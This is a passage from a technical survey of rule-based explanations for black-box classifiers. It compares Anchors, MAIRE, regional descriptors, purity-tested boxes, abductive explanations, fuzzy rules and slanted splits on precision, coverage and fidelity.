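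The networks had about 25 neurons per layer. The datasets were Adult, lending and recidivism, with every continuous feature already divided into intervals. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 for 300 inputs from each dataset. The table shows the average difference between the reported and counted precision. "Nearby" inputs satisfy the anchor and differ from the original input in at most half of the remaining features.

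| Dataset | Difference: all inputs | Difference: nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On Adult, the counted precision was therefore only about 0.65. But the count weights all combinations of feature values equally, including implausible ones, while Anchors takes its values from real rows. The differences show that a rule with 99% precision under one distribution can fail for about a third of the inputs under another, but they don't prove that Anchors misjudged precision under its own perturbation distribution.

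A similar check is possible for any black box. Narodytska and colleagues point out that random sampling is enough when all combinations of feature values are valid. Model counting becomes useful when the inputs must meet further constraints, such as being near the original input.

### Searching for large boxes directly

*MAIRE* looks for the box around x with the highest coverage whose precision meets a target. It adjusts each feature's lower and upper limits directly, whereas Anchors chooses from ready-made intervals. Coverage and precision are both calculated by counting training points, so they stay flat as a limit moves and then jump when it passes a point. This is a problem for the usual optimisation methods, which need a slope to follow.

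The method therefore replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a curve that rises gently to 0.2, jumps to 0.8 and then rises gently towards 1. The optimiser uses the slopes to move the limits in the direction that increases approximate coverage and, whenever the actual precision on the training points is below the target, approximate precision too. A penalty keeps x inside the box. Finally, the method removes conditions one at a time until the rule is short enough for the user.

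For the Adult data, one resulting rule predicts an income of at most $50,000 for people aged over 17 and at most 43 who have a high-school education and capital losses of at most $1,291. It has a precision of 0.95 and covers 35% of the data.

*MAIRE* proves that approximate coverage stays close to actual coverage, but only if the gently rising parts of the curve add up to less than 1/(2D), where D is the number of features. In the experiments they add up to 0.4, so the proof applies only to a single feature. On Adult, approximate precision had a mean squared error of 0.32, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 0.5. This error affects how well the search works, but the method still measures the final precision exactly on the training points.

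The bigger limitation is that it measures precision only on those points. If a box has a true precision of 95%, there is a 21% chance that 30 random points inside it include no errors. The risk is higher after a search, because the search tends to select boxes that happen to exclude the known errors. Freely adjustable limits also didn't guarantee better results. On German credit, rule sets covered more test inputs when the researchers first divided the features into intervals, and they could not explain why.

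Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, look for the largest box around x in which every prediction stays within a chosen range. This range can apply to the score, for example a default probability between 30% and 60%, so the box can tell the reader more than that the label stays the same. Their example is a 22-year-old woman whom a model classifies as a moderate credit risk:

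| Feature | Applicant | Box (all features may change together) | Range if only this feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19 to 22 | 19 to 75 |
| Amount in euros | 4,000 | 4,000 to 5,389 | 2,127 to 8,424 |
| Duration | 30 | 26 to 33 | 6 to 44 |
| Housing | Rents | Rents | Any |

The box supports statements such as "even if you asked for 5,000 euros, you would still be a moderate risk". But the prediction need not change at the box's limits. For example, the applicant will leave the box when she turns 23, although changing her age alone to any value in the data would not change her classification.

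Dandl and colleagues adapted three existing search methods. MaxBox starts with a large box and repeatedly cuts away points with the wrong prediction, while discarding boxes that can no longer become the largest. PRIM also starts with a large box, peels strips off the edges until no errors remain, then adds strips back where it can. The third method is a version of MAIRE with a precision target of 1. An optional last step samples new points, removes strips with errors and adds strips that appear to have none.

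The 2023 comparison used six datasets, four models per dataset and five inputs per model. All three methods had higher coverage and precision than Anchors, which also had a precision target of 1 and divided each continuous feature into 20 intervals. They averaged 184 queries, compared with about 26,000 for Anchors. MaxBox was the most precise. PRIM had the highest coverage but included new inputs with the wrong prediction, though it had found none among the training points.

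Fresh samples also showed that many boxes were too small. On the training data, 60% of MaxBox's boxes were as wide as they could be without including an error, compared with only 6% on new samples. The optional last step raised the 6% to 41% and improved precision and coverage for every method, but it took about 57,000 additional queries and made repeated runs agree less. Although the stated target is a precision of 1, these methods return a box in which the search found no errors.

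### Boxes with a tested purity

Havasi and colleagues (2024) attach a statistical guarantee to the box. They start from a local surrogate g, such as a linear formula, and ask where it can stand in for the black box f. Let e(x) be 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The purity of a box is

purity = P(e(x) = 1), with x drawn uniformly from the box

If the surrogate always predicts the same label, the box is a rule, and its purity is the rule's precision on inputs spread evenly over the box. Purity is therefore an average, so the earlier example with ten features also applies to it.

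One could sample the whole input space and look for the largest box without errors. With many features, however, the samples are so sparse that the search finds huge boxes between them, with a purity close to zero. Havasi and colleagues instead build the box from small groups of features. For each feature, they first find a wide interval around x while all other features stay fixed. They then merge the groups in pairs, adding one feature at a time and searching only inside the intervals they have already found. Each search works as follows:

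1. Sample inputs until 100 of them have e(x) = 1.
2. Use a version of MaxBox, with a limit on its running time, to find a box that contains x, many of these inputs and none with e(x) = 0.
3. Widen the box until each side meets an error or the edge of the data.
4. Draw new inputs from the box. Accept it if none is an error. Otherwise, add the errors to the sample and return to step 2.

This approach works best if the largest box for a group of features always fits inside the largest box for any subset of that group. Otherwise, the method may miss the largest box, but step 4 still limits the errors in the box it returns.

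If the purity of a box is below ρ, the chance that M random inputs contain no errors is less than ρᴹ. To keep this chance at or below δ, the test needs

M = log(δ) / log(ρ)

inputs, rounded up. For a purity of 99% and a risk of 1%, that is 459, whatever the number of features. Since the search tests many boxes, Havasi and colleagues divide the 1% among all the tests and give later ones a smaller share. The first test then needs 507 inputs and the hundredth about 1,340.

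The test is strict because a single error fails a box. A box with a purity of 99.5% meets the requirement but passes the first test only 8% of the time. Accepted boxes therefore had a measured purity of around 99.99%, well above what the user asked for.

The experiments mostly used random forests as black boxes and compared the method with two simpler ones. One takes all inputs within a certain distance of x, and the other greedily expands a small box. On a diabetes dataset with ten features and a linear surrogate, the new boxes were typically about 20,000 times as large as the greedy ones and took 52,000 queries instead of 498,000. On simulated data with ten features, the new boxes contained 53% of the cluster of inputs around x, compared with 14% for the greedy boxes and 0.5% for the distance method.

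The boxes can also expose a misleading explanation. Havasi and colleagues tested linear surrogates that gave a feature a weight of zero. The box was nearly always wide along that feature when the black box ignored it, and much narrower when the black box used it. The experiment favoured the method, because the researchers kept only inputs where the surrogate clearly failed along that feature.

In another simulation, with 30 features, the largest exception-free box was known. With the best settings, the method's boxes were about 50 times as large because the method tolerates a few errors. A box with equal sides and a purity of exactly 99% would be nearly 400 times as large as the exception-free one, so the strict test reduces the gain in size.

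*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) presents a related method that describes a region with many boxes instead of one. It takes candidate boxes from the leaves of randomised trees. A leaf can look pure just because it contains few training points, so the method resamples each box to check its purity.

### What the worst-case bound does not rule out

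The lower bound that Havasi and colleagues prove for finding the largest box is the number of ways to choose half of the D features, which is 252 for 10 features and 184,756 for 20.

The proof relies on an extra region that could be in any of a large number of places. With four features between 0 and 1, suppose the surrogate is correct whenever at most one feature exceeds some value r. It may also be correct when one particular pair of features exceeds r, which would make the largest exception-free box larger by a factor of 1/r. There are six possible pairs, and a query in which only features 1 and 3 exceed r tests only that pair, so in the worst case one has to try the pairs one by one. With D features, the extra region corresponds to one of the possible sets containing half of the features. Each query rules out at most one set, so after L queries, at least the total number of sets minus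 L remain possible.

The bound applies to the hardest cases. If the black box's score is known to be a weighted sum of D features, for instance, D + 1 well-chosen queries reveal the whole formula, so no region can stay hidden. The bound also applies only to finding the largest box. Checking a given box takes 459 queries at the settings above, regardless of the number of features, and a method could still find a useful box that is smaller than the largest.

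The bound has no practical importance for ten features, since the method itself used about 52,000 queries on the diabetes data. It becomes a serious obstacle somewhere above 20 features. The proof covers boxes with a purity of exactly 1, and Havasi and colleagues state without a separate proof that lower targets are at least as difficult. The proof also assumes that one can only query the model, so it doesn't apply to methods that analyse the model's internals.

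### Ruling out exceptions with logic

No finite number of queries can rule out every exception in a continuous box unless something else is known about the classifier. For example, if we know that more income or savings never turns a loan approval into a rejection, a single approval at the box's lower corner, where both are lowest, proves that the classifier approves everyone in the box.

Logic-based methods use the complete model instead. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. For continuous features, this produces rules such as "if income is exactly 0.9 and savings are exactly 0.6, approve", which apply to almost nobody else. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) widens each value to an interval or a set of categories while still guaranteeing the label.

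In their example, a student's final score is the higher of two numbers: the project mark, or 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. All marks are between 0 and 10, and a score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. The quiz and project marks alone guarantee the B, because the project keeps the score at 8 or above, and even perfect exam and homework marks would bring the weighted sum only to 8.5.

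The algorithm widens the quiz range by raising its upper limit in steps of 0.2, checking each time whether any exam and homework marks could change the grade. At 6.6, the weighted sum can reach 8.98, which is still a B, but at 6.8 it can reach 9.04, which is not. The quiz mark can fall to 0 because the project mark is enough for a B. After the algorithm widens the project range too, the rule is "if the quiz mark is at most 6.6 and the project mark is between 7 and 8.8, the grade is B". If marks were uniform and independent, this rule would cover about 12% of students.

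The resulting box can't grow in any direction, but it may not be the largest possible box, because its size depends on which feature is widened first. For the loan applicant with income 0.9 and savings 0.6, widening income first gives "income over 0.4 and savings at least 0.6", which covers 24% of applicants. Widening savings first gives "income at least 0.9 and savings over 0.1", which covers 9%.

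Each check requires a proof by a logic solver. For random forests and other tree-based models, Izza and colleagues only need to consider the intervals between the model's cut-points, because moving a feature's value within an interval doesn't change the model's output. In their 2023 tests on 38 datasets with forests of 100 trees, an explanation took 7 seconds on average and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset.

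The rules can be long, however. The average explanation used 5.6 of 12 features on Adult, 12.3 of 21 on German credit and 35.9 of 60 on a dataset of sonar signals. Widening the rules' intervals makes them apply to more inputs but doesn't make the rules shorter.

Neural networks require other techniques. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes one that calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can take when a feature varies freely. If the lowest possible output for the predicted class is above the highest possible output for every other class, the explanation can omit the feature without a more computationally intensive proof.

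A rule guaranteed over all inputs must also hold for inputs that cannot occur because of relationships between the features. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring these relationships can produce a very large number of redundant explanations. They propose definitions that account for the relationships and use coverage to discard the redundant explanations.

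A rule with no exceptions does not show how the model's score varies within the region it covers. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) emphasises that abductive explanations guarantee the predicted class but not the model's confidence.

### When does an anchor provide information?

Günther and colleagues (2025) ask what someone can learn about a classifier from one explanation. They begin with a set of functions the classifier might be, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The prediction for x rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the functions left after it are less flexible as a group than those left after the prediction alone.

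They measure flexibility with Rademacher complexity. One draws n random inputs, gives each a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and finds the function in the set F that matches these labels best. The complexity is the average quality of this best match:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢ · f(xᵢ) ]

An explanation is informative if it lowers this number. Merely excluding a few functions isn't enough.

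Suppose an anchor comes with its exact precision, 95%, and the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can put each of the n inputs in its own tiny leaf and give it any label. These leaves contain almost none of the probability, so the rest of the tree can still bring the precision to exactly 95%. The anchor is compatible with every set of labels for the n inputs, so it is not informative.

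A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can't match every possible labelling of arbitrarily many inputs. If it needs all its leaves to match labels in one small part of the box, its predictions elsewhere are constrained and may not give the stated precision. For such trees, anchors are informative once n is large enough. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth, because an input in its box has zero probability of having the other label.

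This result is narrower than the word "informative" suggests. The definition allows the function to depend on the n inputs, but a lender's classifier exists before the next applicants arrive. A rule with 95% precision for that classifier will be right for about 95% of the new applicants it covers, provided they come from the same distribution. An imperfect anchor still can't establish how the classifier treats any particular list of people.

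The definition also separates informative explanations from uninformative ones but doesn't yet measure how much information they contain. For trees of any depth, an anchor with 99.99% precision is uninformative and one with 100% precision is informative, although a user would hardly notice the difference. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also that it is unclear how simple a classifier must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

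They nevertheless conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and other high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the classifier is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. A proven precision of 1 would also be enough for anchors, but sampling can't prove it.

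## Do fuzzy rules or slanted boundaries repair the loss?

Crisp rules fit smooth scores poorly because their conditions switch abruptly and the box-shaped regions they define can't follow a slanted boundary. Fuzzy rules make the conditions gradual, and slanted splits let one condition combine several features. Either approach can reproduce the two-feature loan classifier exactly, but experiments on real data show much less benefit.

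### How fuzzy rules reach a prediction

A fuzzy rule uses words such as "low" and "high" where a crisp rule has a cut-point. Each word stands for a fuzzy set with a membership function, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a value belongs to the set. Tekin uses triangular functions, which rise in a straight line from 0 at a to 1 at b and fall back to 0 at c:

membership(x) = max(0, min((x − a)/(b − a), (c − x)/(c − b)))

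Membership in a feature's lowest and highest sets stays at 1 out to the edge of the data. Neighbouring sets overlap, so an income can be "medium" to a degree of 0.7 and "high" to a degree of 0.3.

A rule's firing strength is the degree to which all its conditions hold together. Tekin multiplies the degrees, so two conditions that hold to 0.7 and 0.5 give a firing strength of 0.35. Other systems take the smallest degree. Rules with different conclusions often fire for the same input, so the system needs a vote. Tekin's picks the label with the highest total of

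firing strength × confidence²

over the rules for that label. Confidence is a fuzzy counterpart of precision. It is the share of a rule's total firing strength on the training data that comes from inputs to which the black box gives the rule's label.

Tekin illustrates the vote with a 22-year-old defendant who has five prior offences. Three rules predict reoffending, with firing strengths of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.78 and confidences of 0.74, 0.69 and 0.71. Their votes add up to 1.13, and no rule votes the other way. (These figures can't all be right. The first rule requires a low age and many prior offences, the third only many prior offences, and multiplying by another degree can't raise 0.78 to 0.82.)

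### An applicant near the cut-point

In the loan example, let the degree of "high income" equal the income itself and the degree of "low income" equal 1 minus the income, and treat savings the same way. Two fuzzy rules are enough:

- If income is high and savings are high, approve.
- If income is low and savings are low, refuse.

The table compares fuzzy rules and slanted boundaries with the crisp rule "if income is over 0.5 and savings are over 0.5, approve; otherwise refuse". It uses the earlier applicant, who has savings of 0.6 and whose income drops from 0.51 to 0.49.

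| Income | Crisp rule | Firing strength: approve | Firing strength: refuse | Fuzzy rules | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Approve | 0.306 | 0.196 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.49 | Refuse | 0.294 | 0.204 | Approve | Approve |

The firing strengths hardly change when the crisp label flips. The fuzzy rules also classify all the other applicants correctly. With income i and savings s, they approve when i × s > (1 − i) × (1 − s), which simplifies to i + s > 1. The staircase of crisp conditions needed 50 leaves to reach 99% fidelity to the same classifier.

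This gain comes from comparing rules, because a high income can then make up for low savings. Softness alone doesn't produce it. With only one feature, the rules "if income is low, refuse" and "if income is high, approve" switch labels at an income of 0.5, just as a crisp rule with that cut-point does.

It also depends on the membership functions. Suppose "high" rises from 0 to 1 only between values of 0.3 and 0.7, and "low" falls over the same range. Neither rule then fires for the 18% of applicants who have one value above 0.7 and the other below 0.3. If the system refuses them by default, fidelity is 91%. As the slopes get steeper, fidelity falls towards the crisp rule's 75%.

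With more features, each rule can have a single condition, and the rules' firing strengths can be added up. For ten features of equal weight, 20 such rules reproduce the classifier exactly, whereas the largest exact box covers only 0.1% of inputs. But these rules are a weighted sum written in words. Nearly every applicant satisfies all of them to some degree, so an applicant can't predict the decision from any single rule.

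### Fuzzy versions of TREPAN and LORE

*Extracting fuzzy symbolic representation from artificial neural networks* (Faifer, Janikow and Krawiec, 1999) introduced FUZZYTREPAN, a fuzzy version of Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN. FUZZYTREPAN grows a fuzzy decision tree, in which an input can follow several branches at once, each to a certain degree. It also adds heuristics for generating artificial inputs, a step in which TREPAN could produce impossible combinations of feature values.

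*Fuzzy-LORE* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) did the same for LORE. It generates neighbours of the input with a search that takes the fuzzy sets into account, then fits a small fuzzy tree to them. A rule's confidence for an input is the smallest degree to which the input meets any of the rule's conditions, multiplied by a measure of how reliably the rule predicts its label. The rule with the highest confidence determines the predicted label. In the paper's experiments, the explanation contains the three highest-confidence rules for that label, whereas LORE gives only one path.

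The black box was a fuzzy random forest that a Spanish hospital uses to assess the risk of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. One patient's HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is exactly 9. This value belongs to the set "8 to 9" with degree 0.2 and to "more than 9" with degree 0.8, so readers who take the names literally will misunderstand the rule. To find a counterfactual, the method looks for a rule with the opposite conclusion and moves the patient's values to the centre of that rule's sets. For this patient, it lowers HbA1c to 6.5, the centre of "6 to 7", though a smaller drop might also have changed the prediction.

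*Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to four levels of the disease. In one of its examples, the classifier would put a patient in a lower class if they were on a diet instead of tablets. The classifier has presumably learned that patients on a diet tend to have milder diabetes, so a doctor shouldn't read this counterfactual as treatment advice.

The table compares both versions with LORE and C-LORE-F, which generates neighbours the same way as the fuzzy methods but fits a crisp tree. Counterfactual agreement is the share of counterfactual examples to which the tree and the black box give the same label.

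| Test | Method | Fidelity on neighbours | Counterfactual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (2022) | LORE | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| | C-LORE-F | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| | Fuzzy-LORE | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Four classes (2023) | LORE | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| | C-LORE-F | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| | Multi-class Fuzzy-LORE | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The comparison with C-LORE-F comes closest to isolating the effect of a fuzzy tree, and fidelity did not improve. The setting favoured the fuzzy tree, because the black box was also fuzzy and the tree used the same fuzzy sets. But the crisp trees already had a fidelity of 0.99, so there was almost no room for improvement.

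Counterfactuals did improve. Moving values to the centre of a set may help by keeping them away from the decision boundary, but in the 2022 test the examples were also closer to the original patient than those from C-LORE-F, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The four-class result is harder to interpret because LORE and C-LORE-F handle only two classes, so the researchers ran them once for each class against all the others and averaged the results. Both tests used private data from the same hospital, and the second had only six severe cases among its 417 test patients.

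### Fuzzy rules against crisp trees

Tekin's June 2026 benchmark is much broader. It covers 12 classification datasets and one regression dataset, with 178 to 48,842 rows each. The black boxes come from four families: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Tekin's method extracts global rules as follows:

1. For each feature, fit a small tree that predicts the black box's label from that feature alone, and centre the sets "low", "medium" and "high" between the tree's cut-points.
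2. Keep the four to seven features that reveal most about the label.
3. Turn each combination of sets into a candidate rule. With seven features, there are 3⁷ = 2,187.
4. Discard rules with low confidence or little data behind them, and remove conditions that make hardly any difference.

Fuzzy rules therefore still depend on cut-points. If the tree in step 1 cuts income at 0.4 and 0.7, the fuzzy sets are centred at 0.2, 0.55 and 0.85. On five of the datasets, placing the centres this way gave a mean fidelity of 0.893, compared with 0.868 for centres at evenly spaced percentiles.

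The table gives the main results. "Prediction stability" is the share of predictions that stay the same when the inputs change by a tiny random amount. It doesn't measure whether the rules themselves change.

| Measure | Fuzzy rules | Tree surrogate | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, 12 classification datasets | 0.889 | 0.900 | – |
| Fidelity, all 13 datasets | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.963 (covered inputs only) |
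| Coverage | 99.96% | 100% | 22.8% |
| Prediction stability | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.974 |
| Rules or leaves | 175.8 | 17.3 | 5.0 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.61 | 3.96 | 2.87 |

The fuzzy rules were slightly less faithful than the trees and ten times as numerous. The difference in fidelity on classification was not statistically significant, and Tekin concluded from a further test that the two methods were equivalent to within five percentage points. That margin is generous, because the trees disagreed with the black box on 10% of inputs and a method that disagreed on 15% would still count as equivalent.

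The comparison may favor the trees a little, because Tekin tuned their depth and left the fuzzy method at its default settings. With tuning, the fuzzy rules scored 0.904 on five datasets, against 0.893 for trees. Tekin says both methods were tuned equally in this comparison but elsewhere describes those trees as untuned. In a separate run on all 12 classification datasets, the tree scored 0.920, Tekin's method 0.902 and four other fuzzy methods between 0.668 and 0.886. Tekin had to reprogram those four from their published descriptions, and at least one of the low scores is probably due to a programming problem.

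The number of rules is less of a burden than it seems. About 27 rules fire for a typical input, but using only the strongest one preserves 99% of the full set's fidelity. A greedy selection that covers 95% of inputs needs a median of four rules per dataset and still has a fidelity of 0.873.

Crisp trees may have done well partly because two of the four families of black boxes are made of trees. Tekin also tested artificial data with slanted boundaries, where the fidelity of the fuzzy rules was 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points below the black box's accuracy. Two suitable fuzzy rules can match a slanted boundary exactly, but a method still has to find them. When the label depended on whether two features had the same sign, the fuzzy rules' fidelity fell to 0.736, because step 1 examines one feature at a time. Trees averaged 0.839 but did much worse in one run.

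### Where the black box's output is continuous

If fuzzy rules restored fidelity, they should help most when the output varies smoothly. Tekin tested this on California Housing, a dataset outside the benchmark, where the black box predicts house prices. Fidelity, measured as the share of variance in the black box's predictions that the surrogate explains, was 0.422 for the fuzzy rules and 0.840 for the tree. On the benchmark's own regression dataset, about diabetes, the fuzzy rules scored 0.741, only about 0.03 below the tree.

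Tekin blames the California result on the coarse grid of sets and on rules that each predict a fixed value. Fixed values can't be the main problem, since every leaf of a regression tree also predicts one. The tree can place its cuts wherever the output changes, while the fuzzy method skips step 1 for regression and leaves its sets at percentiles. Tekin suggests rules that predict with a linear formula but has not yet tested them.

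These results contradict the general claim that softer thresholds restore fidelity. But the two methods also choose their features and cut-points differently, so the results don't show that softening thresholds is useless. A direct test would keep the rules the same and vary only the steepness of their membership functions.

### What the other figures leave out

The 0.963 for Anchors is not comparable with the other fidelity scores. Anchors produced valid rules on only seven of the 12 classification datasets, and the inputs it left uncovered probably include most of the difficult cases near the decision boundary.

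Tekin claims that fuzzy rules are easier to read, but tested this with proxy measures rather than with users. Tekin counts 3.6 "chunks" of information per fuzzy rule and 8.6 per tree rule, but each numerical threshold counts as two chunks and each word as one. The numbers of conditions are almost the same. Tekin also contrasts the fuzzy condition "thalassemia is high" with the tree condition "thal ≤ −0.16". The word "high" is easier to read, but a patient can't tell from it how high the value is. The tree condition is obscure mainly because Tekin rescaled the data, and converting the threshold back to the original units would fix that.

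Fuzzy rules can also indicate uncertainty, because rules with opposite conclusions fire at similar strengths near the boundary. Tekin found that this disagreement correlates moderately (0.42) with the black box's own uncertainty. It scored 0.586 at detecting the black box's errors, compared with 0.766 for the black box's own probabilities and 0.5 for guessing. The disagreement is still useful when the black box returns only labels, and it identifies the conflicting rules. A crisp tree can report how often each leaf agrees with the black box, as TREPAN could, although Tekin argues that crisp trees have nothing similar to the fuzzy measure.

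### How many crisp rules is a fuzzy rule worth?

Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues translate fuzzy rules into crisp ones for systems in which the rule that fires most strongly decides the label alone. Their method first divides the input space into regions according to which rules can fire. A region where only one rule can fire gets that rule's label. If several can fire, each is translated into a crisp rule that holds when that fuzzy rule fires most strongly.

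In experiments from 2025, fuzzy classifiers were trained on five datasets and the resulting crisp rules were counted. The table shows results for three fuzzy sets per feature and at most ten rules. RIPPER-k is a standard algorithm for learning crisp rules.

| Dataset | Fuzzy rules | Crisp equivalent | Crisp equivalent, split into boxes | Rules: tree / RIPPER-k | Accuracy: fuzzy / tree / RIPPER-k |
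|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 6 | 69 | 501 | 13 / 2 | 0.89 / 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Iris | 5 | 16 | 121 | 6 / 3 | 0.98 / 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Magic | 6 | 143 | 2,197 | 1,336 / 27 | 0.81 / 0.81 / 0.85 |
| Vehicle | 8 | 686 | 104,102 | 94 / 16 | 0.44 / 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Australian | 5 | 63 | 1,399 | 58 / 4 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.86 |

Five fuzzy rules translate into 16 crisp rules on one dataset and 63 on another, so the number of fuzzy rules is a poor guide to a rule base's complexity. On the Magic dataset, six fuzzy rules were as accurate as a tree with 1,336 rules, but RIPPER-k was more accurate than both with 27 rules. These models were trained to predict the true labels, so the figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity to a black box.

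Even the count after splitting into boxes understates how many plain threshold rules are needed, because the rules inside those boxes can still compare degrees of membership. The two fuzzy loan rules translate into only two crisp ones, since both fire for nearly everyone. But one of those crisp rules is "income plus savings exceeds 1", which ordinary boxes can only approximate.

### Slanted splits

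A slanted split puts such a comparison directly into the rule. It tests a weighted sum of features:

w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ > t

For the loan classifier, both weights and t are 1, and applicants can see from this one condition that extra income makes up for an equal shortfall in savings.

The local method LUX, which Bobek and Nalepa describe in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, allows slanted splits on two features. It selects real inputs near x, including some with other labels, adds a limited number of artificial ones where the black box is uncertain, and grows a tree on them. At each node, LUX first finds the best ordinary split, scored by information gain times the feature's average SHAP importance. It then fits a straight line to separate the classes using the two most important features, and uses this line if it scores higher.

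Bobek and Nalepa use at most two features per split so that they can draw each split on a scatterplot. This limits how closely one split can match the classifier. In the three-feature version of the loan example, the classifier approves when the values sum to more than 1.5. The best possible test on two features is whether they sum to more than 1, and its fidelity is 79%, below the 87.5% of TREPAN's "at least 2 of 3" test.

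In their 2023 experiments, Bobek and Nalepa ranked LUX, EXPLAN, LORE and Anchors on each of 57 real datasets, with 4 as the best rank. LUX had the highest average rank for fidelity (3.40), followed by LORE (2.54), EXPLAN (2.47) and Anchors (1.58). LUX also used the fewest features per rule.

The differences behind the ranks were small. LUX's median advantage over LORE in fidelity, measured as an F1 score, was about 0.01. Some of the largest gaps come from three datasets on which LORE and EXPLAN both score exactly 0.80 with no variation between inputs, which looks more like a placeholder than a measurement. LUX also differs from its rivals in how it selects data and features, and no experiment removed the slanted splits to measure their contribution.

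Using real data had a clearer effect. On artificial datasets with 49 features, 28% of the branches in LORE's trees and 19% of those in EXPLAN's contained no test inputs, while LUX had no empty branches. A counterfactual rule from an empty branch may describe a person who can't exist.

### What slanted rules cost the reader

One LUX rule predicts class 3 if x₂ is at least 7.92 and below 1.00 · x₁ + 12.36. Bobek and Nalepa admit that such a rule is almost impossible to understand without more context, such as the usual range of x₂. The loan condition is easy to read because income and savings are both amounts of money and have equal weights. But a weighted sum of age and blood pressure has no natural unit, and the reader can't judge age or blood pressure separately.

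More features make this worse. Bobek and Nalepa cite earlier work that rewrote a neural network as a decision tree with linear inequalities at its nodes. The tree approximated the network well, but Bobek and Nalepa regard it as just another black box.

They also tested LUX on 19 people with basic knowledge of data science. Twelve saw the scatterplots and seven had only the text. Both groups predicted the model's output from the explanations and tried to improve a counterfactual example. Their scores and times were similar, and they rated LUX almost equally, at 3.62 out of 5 with the plots and 3.57 without. The groups were too small to rule out a useful effect from the plots, and several participants struggled because the features had no meaningful names. The study didn't include ordinary one-feature rules, so it can't show how much harder slanted ones are to read.

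## How do precision, coverage and length trade off in practice?

Most rule-based explanations still use rules that cover box-shaped regions, although fuzzy and slanted conditions change that shape. In a box, precision, coverage and length limit one another, so a method that fixes one in advance usually does worse on another.

### How the three measures constrain each other

Adding a condition to a rule never raises its coverage, because every input that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. Precision can rise or fall. In the two-feature loan example, the rule "if income is over 0.5, approve" has a precision of 0.75. Adding "savings over 0.5" raises it to 1, while adding "savings at most 0.5" lowers it to 0.5. A condition raises precision only if it removes a larger share of the rule's errors than of its correct cases.

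To reach a higher precision target, a method can add conditions to a rule or narrow the intervals the rule already has. This choice affects coverage. At a precision of 0.95, the best loan rule with two conditions covers more than three times as many applicants as the best rule that uses only income. Once a single rule covers as many inputs as the target allows, only additional rules can cover more, and they make the explanation longer to read.

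The share of inputs that have the rule's label sets another limit. If this share is p, the correct cases in the box can't exceed p, so

coverage ≤ p / precision

About 24% of the people in the Adult dataset earn over $50,000. If a black box assigns its labels in the same proportions, a rule that predicts an income above $50,000 with a precision of 0.95 can cover at most 25% of people, while one that predicts a lower income with the same precision can cover up to 80%. A method's average coverage therefore depends partly on which inputs it explains.

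### What happens as the precision target rises

Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures of how faithful an explanation is. If f(x) is the black box's label for an input x, and e(x) is the explanation that x receives, then

consistency(x) = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x))

sufficiency(x) = P(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′)

Consistency compares x with inputs that receive the same explanation. Sufficiency compares x with every input that satisfies the explanation, including those that receive a different one. The two are equal for a tree, because every input in a leaf receives the same path. For Anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision and can differ from consistency.

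One of the 2022 experiments used Anchors to explain why boosted trees predicted an income of at most 50,000 dollars for a married 38-year-old who works in farming or fishing. With a precision target of 0.5, Anchors returned a rule that covered 7,438 people in the test data, and the model gave 94.8% of them the same label. With a target of 0.95, the rule covered only 1,690 people and its precision was 97.9%. The higher target reduced coverage by 77% and raised precision by three percentage points, although the broader rule had missed the 0.95 target by just 0.2 points on these data. One of the narrower rule's three conditions would tell the worker little, because it limits a census weight, which estimates how many people a row of the dataset represents.

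Dasgupta and colleagues then raised the target step by step on six datasets, including ones on heart disease, chess endgames and forest cover. As the target rose, sufficiency increased, more inputs received an explanation that no other input shared, and estimated consistency fell.

The fall in consistency is probably an artefact. The estimator scores an explanation as 0 if it occurs only once in the sample, because there is nothing to compare it with. True consistency should be 1 whenever Anchors meets a precision target above 50%, since two different labels can't each apply to more than half of the same box. Exceptions can come only from sampling errors or from inputs for which no rule reaches the target.

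Explanations that are unique to one input are hard to check in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues used a tree with 2,048 leaves to explain its own predictions, so consistency and sufficiency were both exactly 1, but the estimate needed 4,300 people from the Adult data to reach even 0.9. They also prove that if every input gets its own explanation, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect method from one that scores 0.5 on both measures. For a rule that covers a narrow region, one can query the black box on generated inputs instead, but this measures precision under a different distribution than the real data.

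### Anchors against a surrogate tree

*ReasonX* compares Anchors with a global surrogate tree on 100 test inputs from the Adult dataset, with boosted trees as the black box. Anchors searches for a new rule for each input. The tree's rule is the path the input follows, used only if the tree gives the same label as the black box and the leaf's estimated fidelity reaches the requested precision.

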